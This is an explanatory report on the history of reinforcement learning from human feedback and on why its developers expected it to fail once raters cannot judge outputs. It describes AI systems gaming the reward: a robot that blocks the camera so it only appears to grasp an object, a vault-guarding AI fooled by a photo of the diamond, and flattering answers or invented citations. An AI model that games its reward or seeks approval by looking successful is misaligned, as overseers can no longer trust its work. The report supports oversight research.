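# Why RLHF's developers did not expect it to be enough for superhuman AI

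## How RLHF works and who developed it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the ones they prefer, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the AI system learns to produce outputs that the separate model predicts people will prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, two AI companies, developed the modern version in 2017 and tested it on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI then applied it to language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next, and RLHF became the standard way to turn them into assistants like ChatGPT.

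Several of the people who developed RLHF wrote, both before and after its success, that it would break down once people could no longer judge the outputs. They based this on how the method uses human judgment in training.

### The three steps

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, such as a video game score, and changes so as to get higher numbers. But nobody has a formula for how well a table has been cleaned. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) warned that a simple formula that roughly captures the goal will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing what the person wants. Having a person score every attempt was impractical because the learning algorithms needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So the team had people judge a small sample and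 trained a model to predict their judgments on the rest.

RLHF begins with people comparing a model's outputs. In the 2017 work, a rater (a person whose judgments supply the training signal) watched two clips of a simulated robot or a game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, declared a tie, or passed. The team asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores. With language models, raters compare text instead of clips. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had each rater rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, so a rater could read a prompt once and produce six to 36 comparisons. They generally told raters to skip cases outside the raters' expertise.

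Next comes the reward model, a neural network that takes an output and returns a single number, its score. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the scores to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of outputs A and B, and exp is the exponential function, which turns any score into a positive number. Each output's chance of winning is its positive number divided by the sum of both. Equal scores give each output a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring output about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points gives it about 95. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes none of the probabilities. Christiano and colleagues compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance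 that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model's network to make these probabilities match the raters' choices. For each pair, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the output the rater picked. If the picked output was one point ahead, the error is 0.31. If it was one point behind, the error is 1.31 and the network changes more. Whether an output is true or useful affects the error only so far as raters noticed.

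Raters are also noisy. Those who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues held back one group of raters' choices from training, the reward models predicted about 70 per cent of them correctly. The 2017 team had allowed for noise by assuming a 10 per cent chance that a rater answered at random. This assumption accounts for carelessness but not for mistakes that most raters make in the same direction, which the reward model learns as if they were preferences.

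The last step is reinforcement learning. The AI system receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, raters ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning then ran on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Because no person takes part in this step, the raters' knowledge reaches the system only through the reward model's predictions of their choices.

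The reward model's predictions are reliable only for outputs similar to the ones raters compared, and training can lead the program to produce different ones. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the game Pong. When they fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played the same volley over and over. To prevent this, they kept collecting comparisons while the program learned.

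For language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, added a penalty for drifting from the starting point, an idea they took from earlier work by Jaques and others. The reward for answer y to prompt x becomes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the system in training now gives to that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it used to be, the answer loses about 2.3β from its score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the system from collapsing onto one stock answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model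 has data. The price is a lower score. When Ziegler and colleagues let a model drift further, it earned more reward and wrote less natural text.

OpenAI made the starting model for InstructGPT by having raters write sample answers to about 13,000 prompts and then training GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, to imitate those answers.

### The people and the projects

Learning from people's preferences is older than any of these projects. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier work and claimed only to have scaled the approach up to modern neural networks and much more complex behaviour. An undated Arbital essay, *Efficient feedback*, already contains the central idea, which is to train an evaluator to predict human ratings and use it to train a question-answering system alongside it. The essay's author treats this as something still to be made to work. The author leaned towards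 comparisons over absolute scores because comparisons stay usable as the system improves, while absolute scores would need continual adjustment.

Much of the later history comes from Paul Christiano, who took part in it. He joined OpenAI in 2017 after a PhD in learning theory and led its language model alignment team (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend). He had left by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) dates his first post on the topic to 2015. When he started full-time at OpenAI, he considered simulating the feedback with an algorithm. His manager, Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, convinced him that going straight to human judgments would be more compelling.

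The resulting 2017 paper had six authors. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind, and the conference version lists Tom Brown at Google Brain. In its plainest demonstration, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and flip again. Nobody had a reward formula for a backflip, but Hopper learned it from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. DeepMind (2017) used the backflip in its announcement to illustrate what feedback from a non-expert could teach. The researchers judged that task themselves, though, while contractors judged most of the standard benchmark tasks. This probably made little difference, since anyone can recognise a backflip.

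Other tasks were harder to judge. In the Atari game Qbert, the program failed to learn to beat the first level from human feedback, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game confuse viewers.

Moving from robots to text took longer than Christiano had planned. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype on an older kind of language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined around the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge, and in 2018 he started a larger team to work on language models. That team produced the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model to continue a text in a chosen style, and raters preferred its continuations to the original model's 86 per cent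 of the time. Summarizing took 60,000 comparisons, and the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, and some raters seem to have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2* reported that the models matched the raters' preferences, "though those preferences did not always match our own".

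Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. In its 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues dealt with the copying problem partly by training the raters, answering their questions in a shared chat room and repeatedly checking the raters' judgments against their own. The two groups agreed about 77 per cent of the time. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that had learned from human feedback then beat one about ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. Raters preferred the small model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for the large model's. Part of the gain came from the feedback models writing longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered their score by about five percentage points.

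Some of the team then began applying the method to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory. Leike, who had spent four years on RLHF and related methods at DeepMind, moved to OpenAI and took over Christiano's old team. The paper by Ouyang and colleagues lists Lowe and Leike as joint team leads.

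Its main result was that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. About 40 contractors supplied the training judgments. A second set of raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the models had not simply learned the tastes of a few contractors.

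Training on human preferences did not always make the models' answers better. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, most of the InstructGPT models improved on GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter one did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the researchers asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, the largest InstructGPT model answered that nobody could accurately predict it. They suspected that the model hedged on questions with plain answers partly because raters had been told to reward humility and the reward model had learned to do the same.

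ChatGPT followed in November 2022. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, led the reinforcement learning team that developed it, according to Manke, who interviewed him for the University of California, Berkeley. He was also the lead author of the 2017 paper that introduced the algorithm the InstructGPT team used for the reinforcement learning step. From 2022 to 2024, he co-led the group that prepared models for ChatGPT, according to Stanford HAI's short biography, *John Schulman*. Leike told Filan in a 2023 interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that ChatGPT's alignment at the time involved "a lot of" RLHF.

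This report concerns the expectations of the people who wrote these papers or led these teams: Christiano, Leike, Amodei, Irving, Lowe, Schulman and their co-authors. They worked for different companies and had different purposes. Christiano and Irving treated RLHF as a first step and were interested early on in what would come after it. Lowe's group set out to make it work in a product. Schulman, as Christiano describes him, was a reinforcement learning researcher who turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. The InstructGPT paper has twenty authors, and signing a paper about the models of 2022 did not commit any of them to a view about superhuman systems, meaning systems whose outputs the people supervising them could neither produce nor check. What any one developer wrote about the limits of RLHF is therefore mainly evidence of that person's own view.

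Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. RLHF Book's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture accompanying a textbook on the method, describes developers using preferences "when there is no right answer", as when choosing the better of two poems. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly, without a human rater. They can also have an AI system judge outputs against written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model or running reinforcement learning. Work on the older method has continued. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the reward model and the language model together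 as new comparisons come in, and report that RLHF then needs far less data.

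## What the developers wrote before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so anything RLHF's developers wrote about its limits before then was not a reaction to ChatGPT's success. They wrote about those limits often and had two different worries. Sometimes they worried that judging an output properly would take a person hours, when training needs thousands of judgments. At other times they worried that people would be unable to judge the output at all. Past some level of difficulty (the evaluation limit), raters' judgments stop tracking how good an output is, however long the raters look.

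If judging is expensive, more money can solve the problem by paying for more hours of it, but money doesn't help a rater who cannot follow the output. A developer who called a task slow or awkward to judge had therefore not yet predicted that plain RLHF, in which raters judge unaided, would fail.

### Christiano's posts of 2015 and 2016

Christiano began posting about these questions while he was a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley. He wanted training methods that would keep working as AI systems improved. Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, an undated essay, appears to belong to the same series, since Christiano's blog was also called AI Control. It defines AI control as getting AI systems to do what people want as well as they can. Reinforcement learning is good at producing systems that pursue a goal defined directly by their experiences, such as a score, but human values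 may not fit that form. The best AI systems might then pursue simple stand-ins for what people want. The author did not think this was happening yet.

By 2016 Christiano had stated the problem more precisely. He imagined a learning system, A, and an overseer, H, who is smarter than A, makes good decisions, and evaluates what A does. He asked how H should evaluate A so that A's best strategy is to make good decisions too. He allowed any number of consultations with H and accepted that the resulting evaluation might be impractical. A working system would also need ways to learn from only a few rewards and to avoid rare catastrophes.

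The simplest approach Christiano considered was direct supervision, in which H looks at A's behaviour and judges it. RLHF is a version of this with a person as H. The approach relies heavily on H being smarter than A, which is a safe assumption when a person is judging a simulated robot. If A becomes smarter than H, it may find behaviour that H wrongly judges to be good, and the training would not correct the mistake. Christiano proposed keeping the overseer smarter than A by giving the person copies of the AI system in training as assistants, so that the person could judge better than they could alone.

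He also raised the worry with funders. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that gives grants for AI safety research, recommended $50,000 for his project "Counterfactual Human Oversight". In his project summary, reproduced in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, he wrote that human control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI becomes more capable. This is mostly a complaint about cost, since he was describing a person who has a say in every decision.

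*Supervising AI Growth*, an undated Future of Life Institute article about the same grants programme, describes the evaluation limit more clearly. It compares a complex machine to a large organization of people, which may end up pursuing goals that people would not like if its tasks are too complex for any one person to understand. According to the article, Christiano's research would help people use AI systems to evaluate more advanced ones. The wording is the institute's, so his own posts are better evidence of what he thought in a particular year.

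### The cost of judging, 2016 and 2017

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five research problems related to accidents in machine learning. Amodei was then at Google Brain, and his co-authors included Christiano and Schulman. One of the problems was "scalable oversight", which at the time meant getting safe behaviour from a system when checking its work properly took too many resources to do often. The term now usually means methods, often using AI assistance, that let people supervise tasks they could not judge alone.

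"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. The designers might want to judge its work by how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designers would use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. These signals don't perfectly match what the user cares about. For example, the robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but set aside a stray phone. Asking everyone in the office whether they have lost something is a good check, but the robot can do it only occasionally.

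To reduce the amount of human judging needed, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but has to do well on all of them. The system might choose which attempts a person should check. Simply ignoring the unchecked attempts makes learning very slow, and the aim was to learn almost as fast as if a person had checked everything. The first method the paper listed was to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions for the unchecked attempts. That is a reward model, and a year later Christiano and others trained one on human comparisons, so RLHF grew out of work on reducing the need for human judging.

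"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that occasional reliable checks would discourage cheating. A robot that hides a mess under the rug breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real reward, so it should learn not to hide messes. But this works only if the check finds the mess. The paper assumed that the designer knows the right objective, or can at least evaluate it somehow, such as by asking a person, and that the difficulty is doing so often enough.

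Elsewhere in the paper they came closer to Christiano's condition. To stop systems from exploiting flaws in a reward, they suggested making the reward a system of its own, which would search for behaviour that the first system rates highly but a person rates low. They noted that this second system would have to be more powerful than the first, "in a somewhat subtle sense". They also warned that a system might have an incentive to coerce or harm a person who helps to determine its reward. They did not develop either point into a prediction about human feedback. They deliberately avoided scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought led to unnecessarily speculative discussion, so their focus on cost does not show that they saw no further problem.

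The 2017 RLHF paper made training with human feedback much cheaper. Christiano and colleagues estimated that learning a reward model cut the amount of feedback needed by a factor of about a thousand. For an Atari game, a day of computing cost around $25, and 5,000 human labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Computing already cost about as much as the labels, so cutting the labels further would save little.

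"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) aimed at tasks where a person can recognize good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. The researchers hoped that learning from preferences would eventually be no harder than learning from a programmed score. They did not discuss tasks where people cannot recognize good behaviour, and they left one such case out of their experiments. The standard robot tasks penalize large torques, which are twisting forces at the joints. A person watching a video cannot see a torque, so the researchers removed the penalty. This was reasonable for comparing human feedback with the tasks' own scores, but it meant that these experiments did not test what happens when the rater cannot see something that matters.

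Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray were more direct about raters' mistakes in OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (13 June 2017). They wrote that the algorithm could do only as well as the evaluator's intuition about "what behaviors look correct". They described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Raters preferred what looked like a successful grasp, so training reinforced this behavior.

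The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. Anyone could have spotted the trick from a different angle, so the example is weak evidence about tasks beyond human understanding. But it shows how training can reward the appearance of success when raters cannot tell it from the real thing. The robot did not need to intend to deceive anyone, because the raters' choices were enough to teach it the behaviour.

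The same announcement reported that programs trained on human feedback sometimes reached superhuman performance in the tested environments. People could still supervise them, because a person who plays an Atari game badly can often tell when someone else is playing it well. A program can therefore outperform people at a task while they are still able to evaluate its performance.

### Three proposals in 2018

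In May 2018, eleven months after the RLHF paper, *AI safety via debate* made the first explicit prediction that human judgment would fail on some tasks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all at OpenAI, wrote that having people judge during training which behaviour is safe and useful can fail if the task is too complicated for a person to judge directly. OpenAI's announcement gave the examples of an AI system working in computer security and one coordinating a large number of industrial robots, both of which handle more information than a person can take in by watching a clip. The paper proposed that two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge, who would then have to evaluate only the argument.

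That October, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei wrote that learning from human demonstrations or judgments fails when a task is too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. The debate paper had said only that it can fail. OpenAI's announcement of the new paper suggested that designing a complicated transit system might be such a task. The paper's remedy, iterated amplification, builds a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier parts of it.

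Both papers assumed that unaided human judgment would fail on hard enough tasks, but neither measured how raters' judgments get worse as tasks get harder. The amplification experiments used simple algorithmic problems with known answers, and a program stood in for the human expert. The results were evidence that amplification could work on such problems, but they did not test the claim about human raters, which remained a plausible argument.

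Leike was more optimistic about how far ordinary human evaluation would go. In November 2018 he and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, on how to create agents that behave as their users intend. They proposed learning a reward model from the user and training the agent on it, which is the structure of RLHF. They assumed that a system could learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing one.

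They recognized exceptions to this assumption. For example, checking a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as working it out, though asking for an explanation helps, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write. For tasks too complex for people to evaluate directly, they proposed recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained on easier evaluation tasks help the user evaluate harder ones. They wanted a method that would keep working as agents became superhuman in more and more areas, and they regarded any method that would not as a stopgap. So they too expected unaided human evaluation to become inadequate, but they planned to extend the method at that point. Leike was still working on this extension a year later, when the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) described it as the focus of his research.

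### The language-model papers

The papers that applied RLHF to text dealt mostly with the shortcomings of existing raters and models. In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and their co-authors, whose summarizers had learned to copy, wrote that raters often had to choose between summaries with different faults, such as one that was inaccurate and one that missed the point. They suggested less ambiguous questions, such as asking a rater to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. The raters were working with ordinary articles that they could read and check, so the problem was a badly designed question. They did not predict that human feedback would stop working.

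At the end of their 2020 paper on summarization, Stiennon, Ouyang and their co-authors wrote that they wanted to extend human feedback to tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the outputs. They said it would be particularly hard on those tasks to tell whether a system was doing what its designers intended. They suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate, and cited the amplification paper. This is close to the 2018 prediction, though they described an open research problem and did not say that RLHF would stop working.

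"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) reports an experiment that trained several models to pursue the reward model's score with increasing force. The scores kept rising, but past a certain point raters liked the summaries less. The reward model's scores no longer matched people's preferences, but people could still tell that the summaries were getting worse. The experiment is therefore not evidence of the evaluation limit, where raters would not notice the decline, though readers could easily mistake it for that.

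In September 2021, Jeff Wu and six colleagues at OpenAI, among them Lowe, Leike and Christiano, published *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarize whole novels, and chose the task because it was hard to evaluate. A rater would need many hours to read a novel before judging a summary of it. So the model summarized short sections, then summarized its own summaries until one covered the whole book. Raters could judge each step against the shorter text it summarized, without reading the novel. The final summaries matched human-written ones for only about 5 per cent of the books.

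"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" presented progress on tasks that are very difficult or time-consuming for people to evaluate. A reader could still judge the final summaries by reading the whole book, so the main obstacle in the experiment was time, much as in the cleaning robot example. This made novels convenient for research, because people could check whether the shortcut had worked.

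In December 2021, the month Filan interviewed him, Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, published *Eliciting latent knowledge* with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. Their main example is an AI system, SmartVault, that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Many of the sequences are "much too complicated for humans to directly follow", so people judge the predicted picture instead. A model learns to predict these judgments, and SmartVault carries out the actions that score best.

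Training on people's judgments of the pictures is close to RLHF, and it has the same weakness as the grasping robot's training. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, a person would approve the actions that led to that picture. Here people cannot check from a better angle, because they have only the camera and cannot understand the actions. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concluded that this training could not be relied on, and explored ways to make the system report whatever information it already had about the diamond. It presented this as an unsolved problem.

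### March 2022

OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, by Ouyang and others, appeared in early March 2022. They wrote that a disadvantage of working on the alignment of existing systems was that they were not directly facing problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They still thought the approach was worthwhile because it showed quickly what worked and what did not. They called RLHF an important building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems, citing all three 2018 papers, and mentioned the book summaries as an example of a task that people find hard to evaluate directly.

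The paper acknowledges the superhuman case, but it neither claims that RLHF would be enough for it nor predicts that RLHF would fail. The limits it describes at length already existed. The contractors did not represent everyone the models would affect, and most comparisons were judged by only one person. The paper also states that the models were neither fully aligned nor fully safe.

Leike, who had co-led the InstructGPT team, went further in the same month. On 29 March, according to the archive of his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, he published an essay called "Why I'm excited about AI-assisted human feedback". In one of its headings he wrote that RLHF "won't scale", according to *Lessons from Jan Leike*, a collection of his statements. He argued that the method could not directly train AI systems on tasks that are difficult for people to evaluate, because people who cannot evaluate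 what a system is doing do not know whether it is behaving as they intended.

Leike used "scale" to mean handling harder tasks, though people in AI often use it to mean making models larger. His subtitle was "How to scale alignment techniques to hard tasks", and RLHF had just worked on the largest InstructGPT model. He wanted to keep using RLHF but give raters AI assistance through recursive reward modeling, which he had been working on since 2018.

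In another essay published that day, "A minimal viable product for alignment", Leike wrote that evaluation is often easier than generation. He found it much easier to tell whether an idea for alignment research was promising than to think of a good one. He had made the same assumption in 2018. It suggests that he expected human judgment to remain useful on some tasks that people could not do well themselves, though he doubted that unaided judgment would be enough for the hardest of these tasks. That August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that there was no known indefinitely scalable solution to alignment.

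### Who held the doubt

Well before ChatGPT, RLHF's developers doubted that the method would be enough for superhuman AI. Christiano had the main idea behind this doubt by 2016, before he and his co-authors published the RLHF paper. He, Irving and Amodei applied it to human judgment in training four and a half years before ChatGPT. When Leike wrote his essay in March 2022, InstructGPT was already working well, but ChatGPT had not been released.

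Only a few people committed themselves to this view. Christiano did so most often, and he and Amodei co-wrote two of the strongest statements, the debate and amplification papers. Leike had written the 2017 paper with them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. They also had a reason to point out the weakness of unaided judgment, since the debate and amplification papers proposed alternatives to it. But they were criticizing a method they had developed themselves.

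Schulman's and Lowe's expectations are harder to determine. Schulman co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the InstructGPT paper, and Lowe co-wrote the papers on book summaries and InstructGPT. These papers discuss tasks that are expensive or difficult to judge, but they do not predict that plain RLHF would fail.

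## Why human feedback fails when people cannot judge the output

The developers who doubted that RLHF would be enough for superhuman AI gave much the same reason. Put together from their statements, it has four premises:

1. RLHF gets all its information about how good an output is from raters' judgments.
2. The difficulty of the tasks that people can judge does not rise as AI improves.
3. People will use AI systems on tasks beyond that difficulty.
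4. On those tasks, training rewards outputs that look good to raters, whether or not they are good.

If all four claims are true, plain RLHF stops improving a system once its tasks become too hard for people to judge, and it may make the system worse. The argument gives no reason to expect trouble on easier tasks.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave that February, Leike (2023) plotted the difficulty of tasks against AI progress. AI systems can do harder tasks as they progress, but the limit of what people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Leike expected RLHF to start failing around the point where AI's abilities reach that limit, though he gave no date for this and no measure of difficulty. He thought RLHF would help a great deal with tasks that people can evaluate, and that "the real difficulty" lay beyond them.

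Later in 2023 he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that "humans don't scale with AI progress". Improving an AI system does not make people any better at judging it. He thought people could still mostly tell which of two ChatGPT answers was better, because its tasks were not very complex.

OpenAI illustrated the problem in an undated call for research, which described a future AI system that proposes a million lines of extremely complicated code in a programming language it devised itself. A company could pay someone to read all of it, which would take about 35 eight-hour days at one line a second, but a reader who didn't understand the code would learn little. OpenAI expected that people would be unable to tell reliably whether the code followed their instructions or was safe to run, and concluded that current RLHF techniques "might not scale to superintelligence". Leike was firmer in the podcast,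 saying that he and his colleagues "fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale".

### How raters' mistakes become rewards

Training fits the reward model's scores to raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose many raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one, and a share p of them pick the correct answer. The scores that fit best are then this far apart:

r_correct − r_wrong = ln( p / (1 − p) )

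If 90 per cent of raters pick the correct answer, the gap between its score and the wrong answer's is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points. If raters cannot tell the answers apart and choose at random, the gap is zero. If 60 per cent of raters pick the wrong answer because it is persuasive, the gap is ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41 points, so the wrong answer scores higher.

Reinforcement learning can magnify even a gap as small as 0.41. If training penalizes drift from the starting model with weight β, the system earns the highest reward, after the penalty, by multiplying its original odds of giving the correct answer by exp(gap/β). The table shows the result for a system that starts out giving each answer half the time.

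| Raters who pick the correct answer | Reward gap | Correct answers after training, β = 1 | Correct answers after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +2.2 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 2% |

With the heavier penalty, the system ends up giving the correct answer exactly as often as raters picked it. With the lighter one, it almost always gives whichever answer most raters preferred, so if 60 per cent of raters are fooled, the system is wrong 98 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly and that training finds the best strategy, but real training usually achieves neither.

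Hiring more raters doesn't help if they make the same mistake. With 100 comparisons, the estimated gap of −0.41 has a standard error of about 0.20, so the reward model might by chance come out close to neutral. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to about 0.02, and the reward model is almost certain to favour the wrong answer. More raters do help when their mistakes are random. If 55 per cent pick the correct answer, the gap is only 0.20, but it favours the correct answer, and more comparisons make it easier to detect.

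Raters share some mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people in comparisons collected by Anthropic were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training AI systems to score well on models of such preferences sometimes made their answers more agreeable and less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which a bias like this in the comparisons skews the reward and then changes how the system behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it excessively flattering.

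Most of these cases are well within what people can evaluate. A person who looked up the facts could often have spotted the flattering answer, or the invented references that *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines. Raters can tell whether an answer is well sourced only by checking the sources, and collecting preferences usually skips that time-consuming step. So there is good evidence that training can pass on raters' shared mistakes, but it comes from tasks where the raters could have done better with more time or care.

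### Checking results directly

RLHF depends on raters, but developers can train some systems without them. Leike pointed out in his 2023 talk that nobody has to understand a chess program's strategy to train it, because anyone can see who won. The program can become far better than any person while its reward stays accurate.

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the RLHF reward a stand-in for "what looks good to humans" and contrasted it with the actual aim of solving problems correctly. He wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown reinforcement learning with real rewards on a language model in an open domain at scale. He thought this was because real rewards are hard to find for open-ended tasks, such as summarizing an article or telling a joke.

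Developers have since made progress on tasks whose answers a program can check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei writes that reinforcement learning now "finally works in a general sense", which makes it important that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Checking a Sudoku solution takes far less time than finding it. Writing the code for a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but anyone can quickly check whether the site works.

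In the Instagram example, someone who clicks around the site can see that photographs load, but not whether the code leaks passwords. Developers who tested the million lines of code in OpenAI's example in the same way would learn whether the program gives the right results on the cases they tried, but not whether it does something dangerous in other cases. Running the code to find out could itself be dangerous.

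An AI system can become superhuman at tasks with checkable results even if no rater could follow its work. The argument that human feedback will fail still applies where the only available measure of quality is somebody's opinion of the output. Leike gave economic policy as an example of something hard to evaluate, and he doubted that society has a good system for working out which policies are good.

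### How much people can judge

The vertical line in Leike's diagram is a simplification. A specialist can judge more than a beginner, and either can judge more in a week than in three minutes. Developers can move the line by hiring better raters and giving them more time, but AI systems may pass the new line too. Leike proposed giving raters AI assistants, which could improve as fast as the systems they help to judge. The assumption that human judgment stays fixed applies only to people working without such help, as they do in plain RLHF.

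A bigger uncertainty is how far AI can surpass human ability before people can no longer judge its output. Leike's 2018 paper on reward modeling assumed that evaluating something is often easier than producing it, and in 2023 he defended this as a very general principle. He noted that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and people can choose a smartphone they could not build. He acknowledged exceptions. For instance, signing your name is much easier than working out whether a given scribble is your signature.

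If judging work is easier than doing it, RLHF would keep working for a while after AI systems became better than people at a task, but not indefinitely. If people can judge work up to twice as hard as anything they can do themselves, RLHF runs into trouble when the systems' work becomes harder than that. How long RLHF keeps working therefore depends on the size of this margin, and people who have thought about it for years disagree about how large it is.

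Christiano argues that checking is much easier than producing in almost every area of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with it, and testing a quantum computer is much easier than building one. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this overlooks what experts do. In many fields, he argues, the hard part is knowing what to ask and pay attention to, which non-experts don't know. Someone who hires a programmer can see whether the program runs, but may never think to ask how easy it will be to modify later.

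Wentworth also criticized the mathematical intuition behind the assumption that checking a solution is easier than finding one. The intuition comes from NP, a class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show that checking is easy for other problems. Wentworth's counterexample was a program that eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no method can always determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

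Christiano answered that if a program is too confusing to check, the person checking it can send it back and ask for another. He also said that although it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, it is usually easy to confirm one that has been pointed out, and AI systems could point them out.

Both replies are reasonable, but neither does much for plain RLHF. Unaided raters have no AI system to point out flaws. They can reject whatever they don't understand, which would train the system to produce work that people can follow. But as Christiano has described, if an AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator with an inscrutable argument, people can either approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do. Refusing also rewards a system for seeming clear, whether or not it is right.

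In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that he and Christiano disagree because Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than "verification is easier than generation". If checking were generally easy, people could safely delegate all sorts of work. Christiano, however, has said that there are plenty of cases where checking is not easier than generating. Even when checking is easier, people can still get it wrong. For example, a buyer may overlook a refrigerator's faults even though noticing them is easier than building a better refrigerator. RLHF needs judging to be easy enough that raters usually get it right in the time they have.

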